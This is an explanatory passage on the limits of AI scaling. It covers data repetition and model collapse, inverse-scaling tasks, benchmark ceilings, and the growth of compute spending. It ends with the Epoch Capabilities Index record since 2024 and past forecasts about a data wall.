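In practice, repeating training data limits how much a model gains but need not make it worse, because a developer can stop training before the loss starts to rise. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) argues for fitting scaling laws to the lowest loss a model reaches, because that varies much less with the training settings than the whole loss curve does. Finding the right number of passes over the data is harder. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) points out that the best number for a small model may not be the best for a large one if the penalty for repetition depends on model size.

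Some of the damage may also come from poor settings. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) criticises earlier recommendations for using the same settings at every scale. It also considers training several models on the same text and combining their predictions, another use for compute when developers have no new text.

These limits apply to pretraining. For supervised training on long worked solutions, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that repeating examples helps more than adding new ones. So a shortage of text does not necessarily limit the later training that has recently raised reasoning scores the most.

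### Text written by models

Models can also write training text for other models, but this carries a risk called model collapse. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) describes experiments that Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. When each new model trained on the output of earlier ones, rare content disappeared and the output drifted towards the average.

When a model is trained on text written by an earlier model, it can lose rare facts partly by chance. Suppose a fact appears in one passage out of 10,000, and a model that has learned exactly this frequency writes 10,000 passages to train its successor. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the fact. If none does, the successor can't learn it or pass it on. The same would apply to a rarely used reasoning skill.

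Developers who collect web pages now get some AI-written text whether they want it or not. Pew Research Center found in August 2026 that more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release show signs of AI authorship. The figure covers only pages with a detectable date, about 10 to 15 percent of each sample, and Pew warns that these are not a random subset of the web. A separate study of pages in the Internet Archive found a similar share, 35 percent.

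Collapse is a danger mainly when unchecked model output replaces human text. Developers can instead keep the human text and have a model rework it, as Pleias did with Wikipedia articles for SYNTH. The method in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* also starts from human text and aims to let a model learn more from a limited amount of it. Reworked text can't supply facts missing from the original, but it can give a model practice at linking facts. Allen-Zhu's results suggest that ordinary web text provides too little of that practice.

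Better selection also lets developers get more from the available text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Newer text gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency, while newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. They used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, so the ratio between the two gains may not hold for hard reasoning or for large models. Still, the result suggests that counting tokens understates how much developers can still get from text.

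### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Some researchers looked for tasks on which larger models do worse. In June 2022, the Inverse Scaling Prize offered a prize pool of $250,000 for examples. McKenzie and colleagues described the 11 winning tasks in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). In one, the model had to end a well-known saying with an unusual word. Larger models were more likely to give the usual ending, which was wrong, because they had a lower loss on ordinary text and knew the sayings better.

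Another winning task, hindsight neglect, tested whether models could judge if someone was right to take a bet. A player with a 90 percent chance of losing $500 and a 10 percent chance of winning $10 makes a bad decision by playing, even if the player wins. But in the solved examples in the prompt, good bets had always won and bad bets had always lost, so a model could answer those correctly from the outcome alone. Larger models were better at picking up this rule and therefore did worse on the question that followed.

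Many of these declines reversed at larger scale. Jason Wei and colleagues tested the 11 tasks on versions of PaLM with up to 540 billion parameters, trained with five times the compute of the largest models in the prize. Performance declined with size on four tasks, improved on one, and fell and then rose on six, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered the hindsight neglect questions almost perfectly, although its earlier models had done worse on them as size increased.

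Wei and colleagues suggested that tasks on which performance falls and then recovers as models grow contain an easier, distracting task. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones do the distracting one, and only large ones can ignore it. This is plausible for hindsight neglect, but the explanation came after the fact and can't predict the model size at which performance will change direction. A straight line fitted to the smaller models' results would have wrongly predicted that larger models would do worse.

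More recent cases mostly involve the amount of thinking or training rather than model size. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues built tasks, such as simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details, on which reasoning models became less accurate as they wrote longer chains of thought. In the study by Tan and colleagues, the larger Qwen models that got worse at logic puzzles did so after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Individual tasks can still show inverse scaling, but there is little sign of a general decline in reasoning as models grow.

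### Tests near their ceiling

Scores can also level off because a test has little left to measure. A model can't score above 100 percent, and faulty questions lower the practical ceiling. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5 percent of MMLU questions contain an error.

The table describes a hypothetical test whose answer key is wrong for 5 percent of questions, assuming that a model never matches the key's wrong answers by accident.

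| Model's real error rate | Score with a correct key | Score with the faulty key |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 99% | 94.1% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 94.9% |

Between the last two rows the model becomes ten times as reliable, but its measured error rate on the faulty test falls only from about 6 percent to 5. Someone who saw only the score would think that progress had nearly stopped. A score of 98 percent on this test would be suspicious, because a model could reach it only by reproducing some of the wrong answers.

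Developers respond by switching to harder tests. Humanity's Last Exam was meant to stay hard for a long time, but in November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the new model scored 74.2 percent with tools. Each switch also interrupts the record of progress, because nobody can extend a curve from one test to another without putting both on a common scale.

High test scores can also overstate how well a model does real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest overall test scores, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

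### Compute and money

Training compute can keep growing fivefold a year only if someone funds it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has risen 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that single runs will pass $1 billion by 2027 on that trend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of current runs at about $500 million and the next generation at $1 to 10 billion. If these investments don't earn enough, companies may cut back sharply, and further gains would then depend more on better methods.

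Chips may become scarce as well. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that OpenAI's computing power had grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. If they started from 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would hold about 80 percent within five years.

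After that, leading developers could grow no faster than the chip supply. For compute to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, from a level already approaching $1 trillion. Josh You, who wrote the analysis, calls this "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon", but doesn't expect a sudden halt in 2029. Even with a flat budget, companies would keep adding chips, the chips would improve, and researchers could train better models with the same compute.

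As of autumn 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and had reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, while OpenAI's was growing threefold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

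Time and electricity also set limits. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Epoch AI considers runs of more than about nine months uneconomic, and expects developers to reach that length around 2027. Developers could make up for the lost growth by using more chips at once. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI projects that the largest runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power by 2030, and leaves open whether anyone can supply that much.

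The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts that a hundredfold increase in compute leaves 44 percent of the reducible loss, so a fivefold increase leaves about 75 percent and a 2.5-fold increase about 85 percent. If growth in training compute slowed from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, developers would remove about 15 percent of the reducible loss each year instead of 25 percent, even though the relationship between compute and loss had not changed.

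### The record since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to put many benchmarks on a common scale by combining their results into a single score for each model. Harder tests can then distinguish models that have nearly mastered the easier ones. The units have no natural meaning. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the scores of models that set a record when they were released. Among models without reasoning training, the record rose by 6 points a year. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the record has risen by 14 points a year. The table compares some of the record-setting models with the later line, which Epoch AI fitted to data from 1 September 2026.

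| Model | Release | Score | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 |

The first five scores were used to fit the line, so their close agreement with it is expected. Claude Fable 5.2 is a real test of the line. It scored 6 points higher than predicted, at the upper edge of the 90 percent prediction interval (164 to 174). The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI may now be speeding up AI research, but caution that Fable's score is "just one data point".

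This record shows no slowdown. But the index plots ability against time, not parameters or compute, and many things changed over those two years. Leading developers rarely publish parameter counts, and Epoch AI has had little data on the training compute of closed models since early 2025. The trend therefore can't show how much of the gain came from size.

Models of known size in the same data give some idea. Alibaba released six versions of Qwen2.5-Coder in autumn 2024.

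| Parameters | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 87 |
| 1.5 billion | 102 |
| 3 billion | 107 |
| 7 billion | 113 |
| 14 billion | 116 |
| 32 billion | 119 |

The score rises with every step in size, but each doubling of the parameters adds less as the models grow. Google's Gemma models have also improved with little change in size. Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters scored 122 in June 2024, Gemma 3 with 27 billion scored 131 in March 2025, and Gemma 4 with 31 billion scored 142 in April 2026. That is about 11 points a year, compared with 14 at the frontier. Some of the gain may have come from training on more text, and one family is weak evidence about the largest models. Still, much of the recent progress evidently didn't need more parameters. DeepSeek R1, which has the same number of parameters as DeepSeek V3, scored almost 7 points higher after its reasoning training.

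A larger model can score lower than a smaller one. Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, scored 148.7, while Inkling-Small scored 150.2. Their uncertainty ranges overlap, so the smaller model may not be better, but the extra size brought no visible advantage.

### Who predicted what

Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers behind the estimate of 300 trillion tokens, warned in June 2024 of "a serious bottleneck". In an interview carried by PBS, Besiroglu said that developers who hit the limits of their data "can't really scale up your models efficiently anymore". In its first paper, in 2022, the team expected high-quality text to run out by 2026. In the 2024 version, it revised this to between two and eight years away. That period has begun, and models' ability has kept rising. Since developers don't disclose how much text they use, outsiders can't tell whether the shortage is still ahead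 or developers have already found ways around it.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, went further at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, saying that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" because the supply of data wasn't growing. He was right that the fastest gains would come from other methods, since the index began to rise more than twice as fast once developers added reasoning training. But pretraining has not ended, and its returns had not obviously collapsed at the time. GPT-4.5, a model without reasoning training that OpenAI released two months later, scored 137.6 on the index, about 2 points above the trend for models of its kind. It looked disappointing mainly because o1, a reasoning model, had already scored 142.7.

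By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in November 2024 that "there is no wall". As a forecast about ability, this has held up well, since the record was more than 30 points higher two years later. But that does not show that pretraining alone would have produced the same gains, and Altman did not say in his post which input would drive them.

Epoch AI made a more specific forecast in a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind. It examined possible shortages of compute, power and data up to 2030 and found each ["likely to be surmountable"]. Nothing so far contradicts this, but most of the period is still to come. You's May 2026 analysis is more cautious about what happens once the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips.
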